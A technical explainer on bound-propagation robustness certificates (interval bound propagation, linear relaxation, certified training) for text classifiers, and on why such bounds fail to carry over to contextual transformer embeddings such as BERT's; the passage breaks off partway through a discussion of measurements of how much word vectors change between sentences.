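# Bound-propagation certificates for transformer language models and why they do not carry over to new contexts

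## What a robustness certificate says, and about which inputs

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every input in a stated set around one given input. For a model that reads text, the given input might be a film review, and the set might contain every version of that review with some words replaced by synonyms. Researchers want such proofs because neural networks can change their answer after edits that a human reader would hardly notice. Bound propagation, a family of methods that came to text from image classification, builds the proof by computing guaranteed lower and upper limits on the numbers inside the network, layer by layer, up to the output. In a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models, the numbers that represent a word depend on the sentence around it, so limits that hold in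 one sentence may not hold in another.

### Word substitution, and why testing runs out

In an adversarial word substitution, an attacker swaps words for near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. In an example from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), a classifier with ordinary training correctly marked a film review as negative when it began "I've finally found a movie worse than". When "discovered" replaced "found", it marked the review as positive. The researchers drew the permitted swaps from a list of up to eight close neighbours per word and used a language model to filter out swaps that made the text implausible.

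One way to check is to run the model on every permitted version, but this is only practical for short texts. A ten-word text with five options per word (the original and four synonyms) has 5^10 versions, just under ten million, which a computer can check. In the IMDB collection of film reviews, which are longer, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10^31 versions per review and a maximum of 10^271. At a billion versions a second, checking the median review would take about 20,000 times the age of the universe.

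Testers search for versions of an input that the model gets wrong instead of checking every version, so they can miss some. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small image classifier. A standard gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no way to make the network misread a handwritten eight. An exhaustive solver then found a change within the same size limit that made the network read the eight as a two. A model that survives one attack may still fail against a better search.

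### The certificate as a formula

Write $F(x)$ for the class that the model predicts on input $x$, and $S(x)$ for the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of $x$ that the proof has to cover. A certificate for $x$ is a proof of

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

The "for every" ranges over $x'$. The input $x$ is fixed before the proof begins, and the set $S(x)$ depends on it. The same is true outside text. Gowal and colleagues state their specification around a "nominal input", and CROWN, a widely used method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), computes its guarantee for a given data point.

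Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call guarantees of this kind local and contrast them with global ones, which would have to hold for every pair of nearby inputs. Global guarantees are hard to achieve because, if inputs vary continuously and a classifier uses more than one class, some pairs of inputs fall on opposite sides of a class boundary, however close together they are. The global methods that Cullen and colleagues describe avoid this problem by letting the model abstain in a strip between the classes. The bound-propagation methods described below have no such strip and give only local certificates.

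The formula also doesn't include the correct answer. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes every input certifiable but the classifier useless. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate.

To prove the formula without listing $S(x)$, a verifier computes a larger set that is easier to describe and contains every output the model can produce on $S(x)$. Bounds that guarantee this containment are called sound. If the whole larger set falls in one class, so do all the model's outputs on $S(x)$. The model may still be robust when the larger set extends into another class, but these bounds don't prove it.

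### Interval bound propagation

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for each value in the network. It starts from a box, which is a pair of these limits for each input value. For text, Jia and colleagues represent each word as a list of numbers, its word vector. They set the limits for each coordinate to the smallest and largest values among the vectors of the word and its permitted substitutes. The box contains all of those vectors, along with many points in between that do not correspond to any word.

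The box then passes through the layers. Most layers of a neural network are of two types. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. Gowal and colleagues handle it by rewriting each interval as a centre $\mu = (l+u)/2$ and a radius $r = (u-l)/2$:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = W\mu + b, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. A negative weight turns an interval around but does not make it any narrower, hence the absolute value. The new limits are $\mu_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{new}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{new}}$. The other common layer type applies an increasing function $h$ to each number separately, for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves the rest alone. Since $h$ never reverses order, the new limits are just $h(l)$ and $h(u)$.

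In the last step, the verifier checks whether the lower limit on the predicted class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score. If it is, the certificate is complete. The whole process takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

Suppose each word vector is a single number, and the model adds these numbers to a bias of −0.3 and outputs "positive" if the total is above 0. The input is "good film".

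| Word in the input | Its number | Permitted substitutes | Interval | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | nice (0.8), decent (0.5) | [0.5, 0.9] | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| film | 0 | movie (0.1) | [0, 0.1] | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both weights are 1, so the score has centre 0.7 + 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.45 and radius 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, which puts it in [0.2, 0.7]. The lower limit is above 0, so all six versions of the sentence are certified positive without being checked one by one. With a bias of −0.6, the interval would be [−0.1, 0.4] and there would be no certificate. Withholding it would be correct, because "decent film" would score −0.1.

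### Where the slack comes from

The limits in that example are exact, because "decent film" scores 0.2 and "good movie" scores 0.7. Usually the limits are wider than the true range, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on each other. For example, $x - x$ is always 0, but for $x$ in [−1, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2]. It treats the two occurrences of $x$ as independent, so the first can be 1 while the second is −1. The result is sound, because it contains 0, but it is too wide to be of much use.

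Real networks run into this problem constantly because one input feeds many neurons and later layers combine those neurons again. *InTAct* (2025) points out that a single affine layer gives exact bounds for each output coordinate, because each input coordinate enters each output only once. With two layers, the bounds can already be loose. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range over [−1, 1], and the first layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. IBP correctly bounds each value by [−2, 2], but the pairs that can actually occur form a diamond with half the area of the box around it. If the second layer adds the two values, the true result is $2x_1$, which lies in [−2, 2], but IBP gives [−4, 4]. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) identifies this chaining of layers as the reason the problem is so severe in deep networks.

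Some of the slack may be out of reach of any clever redesign. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a theorem for ReLU networks that ties interval imprecision to non-invertibility, that is, to a network sending different inputs to the same output. Classifiers do that by design. (There is also a small matter of rounding. Strict soundness requires the computer to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up; *InTAct* treats the error from skipping this as negligible in practice, which is probably right but is not a proof.)

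Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence between values that IBP discards. Instead of two constants, the verifier keeps two linear functions of the input, one below the value and one above it, and converts them to numerical bounds as late as possible. For $x - x$ the coefficients cancel and the answer is 0. ReLU is not linear, so it needs an approximation. For an input $z'$ between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) encloses the output $z$ in the triangle given by $z \ge 0$, $z \ge z'$ and $z \le u(z'-l)/(u-l)$. For example, $x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ has a true range of [−1, 0] when $x$ is in [−1, 1], but IBP returns [−2, 1]. The triangle gives $\text{ReLU}(x) \ge x$, so the difference is at most 0, and $\text{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$, so the difference is at least $(x-1)/2$, which is never below −1. The relaxation is exact here but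 not across many layers, where it is still generally much tighter than IBP, though it takes more time and memory. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated the method for general network structures, either carrying the linear functions forward from the input or working backward from the output. These linear bounds, like IBP's intervals, are guaranteed only for inputs in the chosen set, so a tighter method certifies more inputs but does not extend any one certificate to a different sentence.

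### Static vectors, contextual embeddings and the transformer

The toy model gave "good" the number 0.9 wherever the word appeared. A representation like this, which the model looks up in a table regardless of the neighbouring words, is called a static word vector. Jia and colleagues used GloVe, a table of pretrained static vectors with 300 numbers per word, in the first certified text classifiers.

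With static word vectors, the box around "good" and its substitutes is the same in every sentence, so a verifier could compute it once and reuse it. The stored box still works if the substitution list varies with the sentence, as long as it covers the longest version of the list. The certificate itself applies to only one sentence, because the other words also affect the score. Jia and colleagues add in a footnote that the box has to be applied before the model combines information from several words.

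A transformer also begins with a static table. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up an embedding for each token in the table, and adds information about its position. In self-attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ that token $i$ can attend to, and turns the results into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The output for token $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ of the values, which the model adds to the token's current vector. Changing one word can change the weights and averages at every position that can attend to it.

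Layer normalisation comes before or after these steps, depending on the design. It takes the vector of one token, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division matters for bounds because a small standard deviation magnifies any uncertainty in the vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the block repeats, a dozen times in BERT-base and far more in large models.

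The transformer produces a contextual embedding for each token, a vector that depends on the sentence the token appears in. "Bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". There is no table of these vectors and no finite list of the contexts that could produce them.

Developers build such models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as sentiment classification. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights and therefore every contextual embedding, so limits computed on the embeddings before fine-tuning cannot be relied on afterwards without a proof that they still hold.

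### Four things "fails to generalise" can mean

Saying that a certificate does not generalise may mean any of four things, only one of which involves a false guarantee.

The simplest case is *no coverage*. The certificate for "good film" covers six sentences, and "dull film" is not among them. The certificate is still valid, but it was computed for a fixed $x$ and the new sentence lies outside $S(x)$, so certifying that sentence requires running the verifier again. Coverage also does not extend along chains of synonyms, and it should not, because these chains can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 words ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

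*Invalid reuse* is the dangerous kind. It means applying limits computed on one set of contexts to a vector that lies outside those limits. Suppose the toy model had contextual embeddings, and "good" ranged over [0.5, 0.9] in all the sentences used to compute the limits. In "hardly a good film", the model gives "good" a value of 0.1, and the remaining words contribute 0. The old interval implies a score of at least 0.2, but the actual score is −0.2, so the "certified" answer is wrong.

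A proof made for one input can be reused for another if the verifier first checks that it applies. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) describes a verifier that stores a region at an intermediate layer after proving that every point in it leads to the desired class. When a new input arrives, the verifier propagates its box up to that layer. If the box lies entirely inside the stored region, the earlier proof covers it and the verifier can stop. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers. Fischer and colleagues measured how often this check succeeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They built up to 25 stored boxes per digit from the training images and tried them on unseen test images. For the smaller of two perturbation sizes, 57.6% of the new regions fitted inside a stored box at the network's fourth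 layer, and 28.4% at the third. For the larger size, the shares were 45.8% and 19.4%.

Those rates are respectable for ten kinds of digit, but more than four in ten new inputs still fall outside every box. The rates also vary widely between networks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) measured reuse in an easier setting, between different perturbations of the same image. With one stored box at each of two preset layers, 87.0% of the queries on one MNIST network fell inside a box, against 0.5% on another network trained with a different method. Using an initial sample to choose the layers and the number of boxes raised the 0.5% to 88.7%. On a network with ordinary training for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the boxes at the preset layers contained 0.0% of the queries. These results all come from image classifiers,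 so they are weak evidence about the rates to expect for text, but the containment condition follows from logic and applies to any network.

Lower certified accuracy on new data means that the verifier certifies a smaller percentage of inputs. For example, a team might certify 70% of its test reviews, then run the verifier afresh on each review in a new set about kitchen appliances and certify 40%. All of these certificates are valid, but the percentage may be lower because the model is less confident on unfamiliar text or wrong more often. Cullen and colleagues warn of this drop when they argue that results on the field's standard image collections may not transfer to the data that users care about.

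The remaining problem is *looseness*, where the bounds are sound but too wide to prove anything. This can happen without a new context, on the same sentence for which the verifier computed the bounds. Jia and colleagues tested a convolutional network on IMDB reviews after training it on randomly substituted reviews. It kept 35.2% accuracy under their strongest search for word substitutions that cause errors, but IBP could certify only 0.3% of the reviews. The true robust accuracy is between those figures. Part of the gap may come from attacks that the search missed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it is due to loose bounds.

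## Certified training on fixed word vectors

Training with the bounds closes most of the gap between 35.2% and 0.3%. Jia and colleagues trained the same kind of convolutional network to keep its intervals narrow, and IBP then certified 74.2% of the IMDB reviews. In the same year, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained text classifiers in a similar way against synonyms and typing errors (*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, 2019). Both methods and their later refinements rely on word vectors that stay the same from sentence to sentence.

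### Which words may replace which

Jia and colleagues started from the substitutions in an attack that Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. The attack looks up each word in a table of counter-fitted vectors, which are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. The word's list $N(w)$ contains its eight nearest neighbours, excluding any beyond a distance limit. The counter-fitted vectors are used only to build these lists, and the classifier takes GloVe vectors as input.

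Whether a substitute on the list is allowed also depends on the surrounding words. A language model computes the log probability of the passage from six words before the word to six words after it, with the original word and with the substitute. The substitute is allowed if the log probability drops by no more than 5, which means the passage becomes at most about 150 times less likely if the logarithms are natural.

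Alzantot's attack recomputed the lists of allowed replacements after every swap, so one swap could allow or rule out others, and a word could drift from its meaning through several replacements. Jia and colleagues compute the lists once, from the original text, and let each word change only once. Every combination of listed words is then a permitted version of the text, so their method can bound each word's options separately.

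The filter can only remove words, so a box around all of $N(w)$ is valid in every sentence. Jia and colleagues train against the full lists and apply the filter only in testing, which makes the test easier than the training. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports 68.60% certified accuracy on IMDB for the same method without the filter, compared with 74.2% with it. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as the choice of test reviews.

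A network could get certificates by basing its answer on words that the attacker cannot change because they have no substitutes, such as those missing from the counter-fitted table. Jia and colleagues therefore remove all words that are not among the table's 50,000 from the IMDB reviews before feeding the reviews to the model.

### Training on the upper bound

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $f(z,\theta)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label of example $z$ a low probability. IBP can carry its intervals one step past the class scores and compute an upper limit $u(z,\theta)$ on the loss over all permitted versions of the text. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the two:

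$$\min_\theta \sum_{z} (1-\kappa)\, f(z,\theta) + \kappa\, u(z,\theta).$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how much the worst case counts. On IMDB, its highest value was 0.8. Lowering $u$ pushes the network towards the right answer on every version and towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

At the start of training the intervals are so wide that $u$ gives little guidance. The researchers therefore shrink each box towards the original word's vector and let it grow back to full size. For the convolutional network, this takes the first 40 passes through the data. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered that network's certified accuracy on held-out reviews from 72.5% to 67.6%, and lowered the certified accuracy of a model that reads one word at a time from 62.5% to 43.7%. Raising $\kappa$ gradually made no useful difference.

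The network also learns to reshape the word vectors. A box has to line up with the coordinate axes, so a long diagonal cluster of synonyms needs a large and mostly empty box. Jia and colleagues pass each GloVe vector $v_w$ through a learned layer, $\phi(w) = \text{ReLU}(Av_w + c)$, and draw the box around the results:

$$l_j(w) = \min_{w' \in N(w)\cup\{w\}} \phi(w')_j, \qquad u_j(w) = \max_{w' \in N(w)\cup\{w\}} \phi(w')_j.$$

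Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, they could not get the convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on held-out reviews.

This step needs static vectors. The right-hand side does not depend on the sentence, because the learned layer processes one word at a time. The box changes while training adjusts $A$ and $c$, but after training it is fixed and works for every sentence. With a contextual embedding $e(w', x)$ in place of $\phi(w')$, the minimum would also have to range over sentences. Even for a single review, it would have to cover every combination of substitutes at the other positions, because those words also affect the vector. For the median IMDB review, that means enumerating up to $10^{31}$ versions, which the box was meant to avoid.

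### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues tested three models on IMDB. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors and ignores word order, the convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters to runs of neighbouring words, and the LSTM reads the words in sequence while updating an internal state. In the second dataset, SNLI, the model has to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. On SNLI, Jia and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model and a decomposable attention model, which compares the words of one sentence with those of the other.

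The first number in each table cell is the accuracy under Alzantot's genetic search for harmful substitutions, and the second is the accuracy IBP certified. The true robust accuracy lies between them. "Random substitutions" means ordinary training on the original examples plus four randomly altered copies of each.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Random substitutions | Certified training |
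|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

Jia and colleagues report two sets of figures for accuracy under attack on IMDB. The published paper's abstract in the ACL Anthology gives 75% for certified training, 12% for ordinary training and 41% for training with random substitutions. The results tables give lower figures for the other two methods, 7.9% for ordinary training and 35.2% for random substitutions. Certified training is the most accurate in both sets.

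On SNLI, models trained with random word substitutions are nearly as accurate under attack as models with certified training, probably because the sentences are short and a few random copies cover more of the possible substitutions. IBP can still certify almost none of the answers from models trained with random substitutions. With certified training, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by at most 2.3 points in each cell of the table, so the bounds can be only slightly loose on these networks.

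Certified training lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered IMDB text from 89% to 81%. The network trained this way reached only 86% on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. After training, IBP took 5 seconds to check 1,000 reviews, while the genetic search took more than three hours on the same reviews.

The attention model is the closest of the five to a transformer. Its attention weights come from products of two uncertain vectors, followed by a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Jia and colleagues derived interval formulas for both operations. The vectors after the attention step depend on the other sentence, but IBP still certifies 72.4% of the pairs because it starts from static boxes and recomputes every later interval for each pair. So context-dependent vectors inside a network do not by themselves rule out a certificate, although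 this network has only one attention step and very few layers around it.

### Limiting the number of changes

A box around every word allows all the words to change at once. Huang and colleagues wanted certificates for at most $n$ substitutions, such as three typing errors, so the box was far too large. They use a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, which contains all weighted averages of a set of corner points.

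Let $x$ stand for the word vectors of the sentence laid end to end, and $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the same thing in each version with exactly one substitution. The corners are $x$ itself and the points $x + n(p_m - x)$, which exaggerate each single change $n$ times. A version $x'$ with $n$ substitutions at different positions satisfies

$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{m_i} - x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(x + n(p_{m_i} - x)\bigr),$$

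so it is an average of $n$ corners and lies inside the simplex. With fewer substitutions, $x$ takes the unused places in the average. The verifier passes all $M+1$ corners through the first layer, records the smallest and largest value of each output, and continues with ordinary IBP.

Suppose a sentence scores 0.8, and any score above zero is classified as positive. Three of its words each have a substitute that lowers the score by 0.3. The box allows all three changes together, which lowers the score to −0.1, so the sentence is not certified. With the simplex for at most two changes, the lowest corner has one change at double size. The score there is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the sentence is certified.

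The first equality in the formula holds only for static vectors. It adds up the effects of separate substitutions, which is correct if each substitution changes only its own word's part of $x$. In a contextual model, replacing one word also changes the vectors of the others, so the effect of two replacements is generally not the sum of their separate effects. Huang and colleagues state that they do not consider contextual embeddings.

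The experiments used small convolutional networks and texts short enough to check every altered version by brute force. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, they allowed up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. This gave as many as 1,436,026 versions of a single test case. A network trained on harmful typos found by an attack called HotFlip kept 74.9% accuracy when the same attack searched the test sentences, but exhaustive checking showed that it classified every version correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences. The network trained with IBP scored 73.1% on both tests. Its accuracy on clean text was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary training.

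Synonym substitutions create far fewer versions of each input to defend against than typos do, and the advantage of IBP training is smaller. Under exhaustive checking, the IBP-trained network reached 76.5% accuracy, the HotFlip-trained network 74.6% and the ordinary network 69.8%.

Huang and colleagues also tested how the choice of word vectors affects verification. GloVe can place two synonyms far apart, which makes the simplex large and the later intervals wide. With counter-fitted vectors instead, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples, though accuracy on clean text dropped slightly. The largest gain was for a normally trained network tested against a single substitution.

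### Pulling synonyms together

*Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains the vector table itself to give small boxes. An affine layer multiplies interval widths by $|W|$, and ReLU never increases them, so the widths at the output are at most a constant times the largest widths among the input boxes. This theorem is a reason to shrink the boxes, but it does not guarantee more certificates, because the constant depends on the network's weights, which training also changes.

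Simply shrinking every box would be harmful, because it would also pull together the opposites that chains of synonyms connect. The loss for a word $w$ therefore has a second term that pushes unrelated words away:

$$L(w) = \Bigl\| \max_{w' \in N(w)} |\phi(w) - \phi(w')| \Bigr\|_1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\tilde w} \min\bigl(\|\phi(w) - \phi(\tilde w)\|_1,\, \alpha\bigr) + \alpha.$$

The first term takes the largest gap between $w$ and its synonyms in each coordinate and adds up these gaps. The second averages the distances from $w$ to $M$ randomly chosen words and stops rewarding distance beyond $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 10.

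Adding this loss to IBP training on a convolutional network raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2, a two-class version of the Sentiment Treebank. The baselines are Wang and colleagues' own tuned runs of IBP training. They kept words that have no counter-fitted vector, which favours high numbers because the attacker cannot change those words. With those words removed, as Jia and colleagues had done, certified accuracy on IMDB is 76.16% without the loss and 82.40% with it. That gain is about six points instead of eight, but still large.

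Wang and colleagues also tested the case where the attacker knows synonyms that the developer did not train on. They trained on a random 10% to 70% of each word's synonyms, then certified against the full list. With plain IBP training, certified accuracy fell quickly as the share shrank. Combining the new vectors with ordinary training kept it fairly steady, and combining them with IBP training gave the best results in most cases.

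They describe this as generalisation to unseen substitutions. The substitutions were unseen only in training, since the verifier had the full list when it computed the boxes. The training generalised in the sense that the networks remained easy to certify against a larger list. The certificate would not cover a synonym that was also missing from the verifier's list. The new synonyms were also easy cases in one respect, because they came from the same neighbour lists as the training synonyms and had fixed vectors of their own.

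### Bounding the slope and the curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, replace the boxes with limits on the network's derivatives. S-GBT stands for Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, and it builds on the Growth Bound Matrix that Bouri and Saoud introduced in 2025. An entry $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ of the matrix is an upper limit on how steeply output $i$ can change with input coordinate $j$. An entry $\mathcal{T}_{ijk}$ of the tensor limits the matching second derivative, which measures how fast that slope itself changes. If a substitution moves the input from $x$ to $x' = x + d$, then

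$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}|d_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}\mathcal{T}_{ijk}|d_j||d_k|.$$

Training penalises the entries of both. The limits hold for every input in the domain, so a verifier could in principle reuse them on a new sentence without first checking that they apply. IBP's intervals for a hidden layer lack this property. The limits again depend on knowing the range of possible inputs in advance, which a fixed vector table provides.

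However, the second sum does not tighten the guarantee. As long as the domain includes the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, the slope limits in $\mathcal{M}$ apply along the whole line, so the first sum alone bounds the change, and adding a non-negative term can only loosen that bound. Penalising curvature may still produce better networks, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

Bouri and colleagues derive the tensor for convolutional networks and LSTMs that read GloVe vectors. For the LSTM, they compute it only for the last step in each reading direction, so by itself it does not bound the effect of a word early in the text. They report gains of up to 23.4 points in "certified robust accuracy" over earlier methods, but they measured accuracy under three search attacks, so their results are not comparable to the certified accuracies of Wang and colleagues.

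The size of the largest gain also depends on which questions are counted. Accuracy under attack rose from 67.3% to 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. The paper defines these figures as percentages of the questions that the network classified correctly before the attack, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 72.8% to 63.3%. As a share of all questions, accuracy under attack rose from 49.0% to 57.4%, or about eight points.

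Even that may be too favorable to the new method. For IBP training on IMDB, the paper lists 81.7% clean accuracy and 76.0% under the genetic attack. These are close to the 81% and 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews, so the paper's baseline figures may also count all examples. If they do, the new method does worse than the baseline on Yahoo! Answers, at 57.4% against 67.3%.

### No certificate for BERT

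None of these four methods certifies a pretrained contextual model. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method with IBP training does not carry over to BERT, because the bounds on the attention layers are too loose. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* applied IBP training directly to BERT and reported "N.A." instead of a certified accuracy on both IMDB and Yelp. It attributes this to intervals that grow exponentially with depth until they are useless. The paper's own method certifies a classifier containing BERT, but it uses IBP only on a shallow network placed in front of BERT and relies on random noise for the rest.

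The failure reported there is that the bounds are too loose. A box around the vectors for a word's options is as valid in BERT's initial token table as it is in GloVe, but the bounds loosen as they pass through the dozen layers that follow. A developer could avoid those layers by drawing the boxes around BERT's output vectors and training only a small classifier on top. The bounds would then pass through few layers, but each word's vector would depend on the sentence it appears in.

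## Why bounds from one set of sentences miss contextual embeddings in another

Interval bounds computed from BERT's output vectors in one set of sentences may not contain its vectors from other sentences. One survey, citing an unpublished manuscript, reports that interval bounds generalise poorly to new contextual embeddings, and a second survey cites the same manuscript for a broader claim about language tasks. The way attention works explains the problem without relying on the manuscript, and measurements show how much the vectors change between sentences.

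### What the surveys report

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes "Does IBP Scale?", a manuscript by Matthew Wallace, Rishabh Khandelwal and Brian Tang, in two sentences. According to the survey, the manuscript demonstrates through experiments on sentiment analysis that IBP methods generalise poorly to "novel contextual embeddings" and to a wider range of language tasks. A summary table in the survey lists the model as a convolutional network and the perturbations as "word embeddings". The survey's reference gives the year 2022 but no journal, conference or archive. Searches found no public copy of the manuscript, so its design and numerical results are unknown.

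Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, repeat that IBP methods generalise poorly across language tasks. They describe the manuscript as a systematic evaluation on sentiment analysis and don't mention contextual embeddings. Their account of IBP covers the same papers in the same order as the earlier survey, sometimes in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. Both surveys also discuss SAFER under the heading of IBP, although SAFER certifies a majority vote over random word substitutions and propagates no intervals. The exact wording of either survey probably doesn't deserve much weight.

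The phrase "novel contextual embeddings" can mean two things. It may mean the vectors that words take in new sentences after a verifier has computed its bounds on old ones, in which case the old bounds can be wrong. Or it may mean a newer kind of vector, in which case the researchers replaced GloVe with vectors from a model like BERT, trained with IBP as before, and certified fewer reviews. Every certificate may then be valid, and only the certified accuracy is low. The convolutional network in the table fits both readings, since it can take BERT's vectors as input. Nothing below relies on the manuscript.

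### How a sentence moves a word out of its box

The toy model from earlier adds up one number per word and a bias of −0.3. Its box for "good" was [0.5, 0.9], but in "hardly a good film" the number for "good" was 0.1. A single attention step can produce this value.

In a toy model, every word starts with a number from a static table, and the attention step replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers in the sentence. (A real transformer adds the average to the word's old vector instead of replacing the vector.) In the sentences used to compute the box, "good" puts all its weight on itself, so it keeps its 0.9, and its substitutes "nice" and "decent" keep 0.8 and 0.5. In the new sentence, "good" puts half its weight on itself and half on "hardly", whose number in the table is −0.7, so its number becomes (0.9 − 0.7)/2 = 0.1. The words "hardly" and "a" put all their weight on "a", which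 has the number 0, so both become 0, and "film" keeps its own 0. The total is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

Widening the box to include the new value fixes the invalid reuse but loosens the bounds. "Good" then ranges over [0.1, 0.9], the lower limit on the score of "good film" drops to −0.2, and the verifier can no longer certify "good film", though all six of its versions are still positive. A box that holds in every possible sentence is looser still. If all the numbers in the table lie between −1 and 1, so does any weighted average of them, and [−1, 1] is a sound interval for any word in any context. But this interval only bounds the score of every two-word text to [−2.3, 1.7], so the verifier can certify none of them.

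The same failure can occur within a single sentence. Suppose that "scarcely", with the number −0.9, is a permitted substitute for "hardly", and that a developer measures the contextual number at the position of "good" while swapping one word at a time. The number is 0.1 for the original sentence, 0.05 with "nice", −0.1 with "decent", and 0 with "scarcely" in place of "hardly", so the box is [−0.1, 0.1]. With both swaps together, "scarcely a decent film", the number is (0.5 − 0.9)/2 = −0.2, which is outside the box. The perturbation set of one sentence includes new contexts for each of its words, and a box computed from only some of those contexts may not contain the numbers from the rest.

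Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and a vector must fall inside its box on every one of them. Suppose a developer draws the smallest box around a word's vectors from $n$ sentences. If these sentences and a new one are independent draws from the same source, the new vector falls outside the box on any given coordinate with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, the chance that its value is the largest or smallest of all $n+1$. BERT-base vectors have 768 coordinates, so after 1,000 sentences a new vector will fall outside on up to 1.5 coordinates on average. That average could result from a few odd sentences with many misses each or from nearly every sentence having one. For this argument to guarantee that at least 95% of new vectors stay inside, the developer would need about 31,000 sentences for each word. Even then, the guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to text from the same source.

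### How far the vectors of real models move

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes between sentences in three pretrained models. These were ELMo, an LSTM model with two hidden layers, and the 12-layer versions of the transformers BERT and GPT-2. The sentences came from the SemEval textual similarity tasks from 2012 to 2016, in which the same words appear in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five different contexts.

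The main measure is self-similarity. For a word $w$ that occurs in $n$ sentences, let $v_j$ be its vector at layer $\ell$ in sentence $j$. Then

$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(v_j, v_k).$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so a static vector, which is the same in every context, has a self-similarity of 1.

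Raw cosines can mislead, however, because contextual embeddings lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words is roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A word whose vectors have an average cosine of 0.95 across contexts looks stable, but if random pairs of words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine of random pairs in the same layer.

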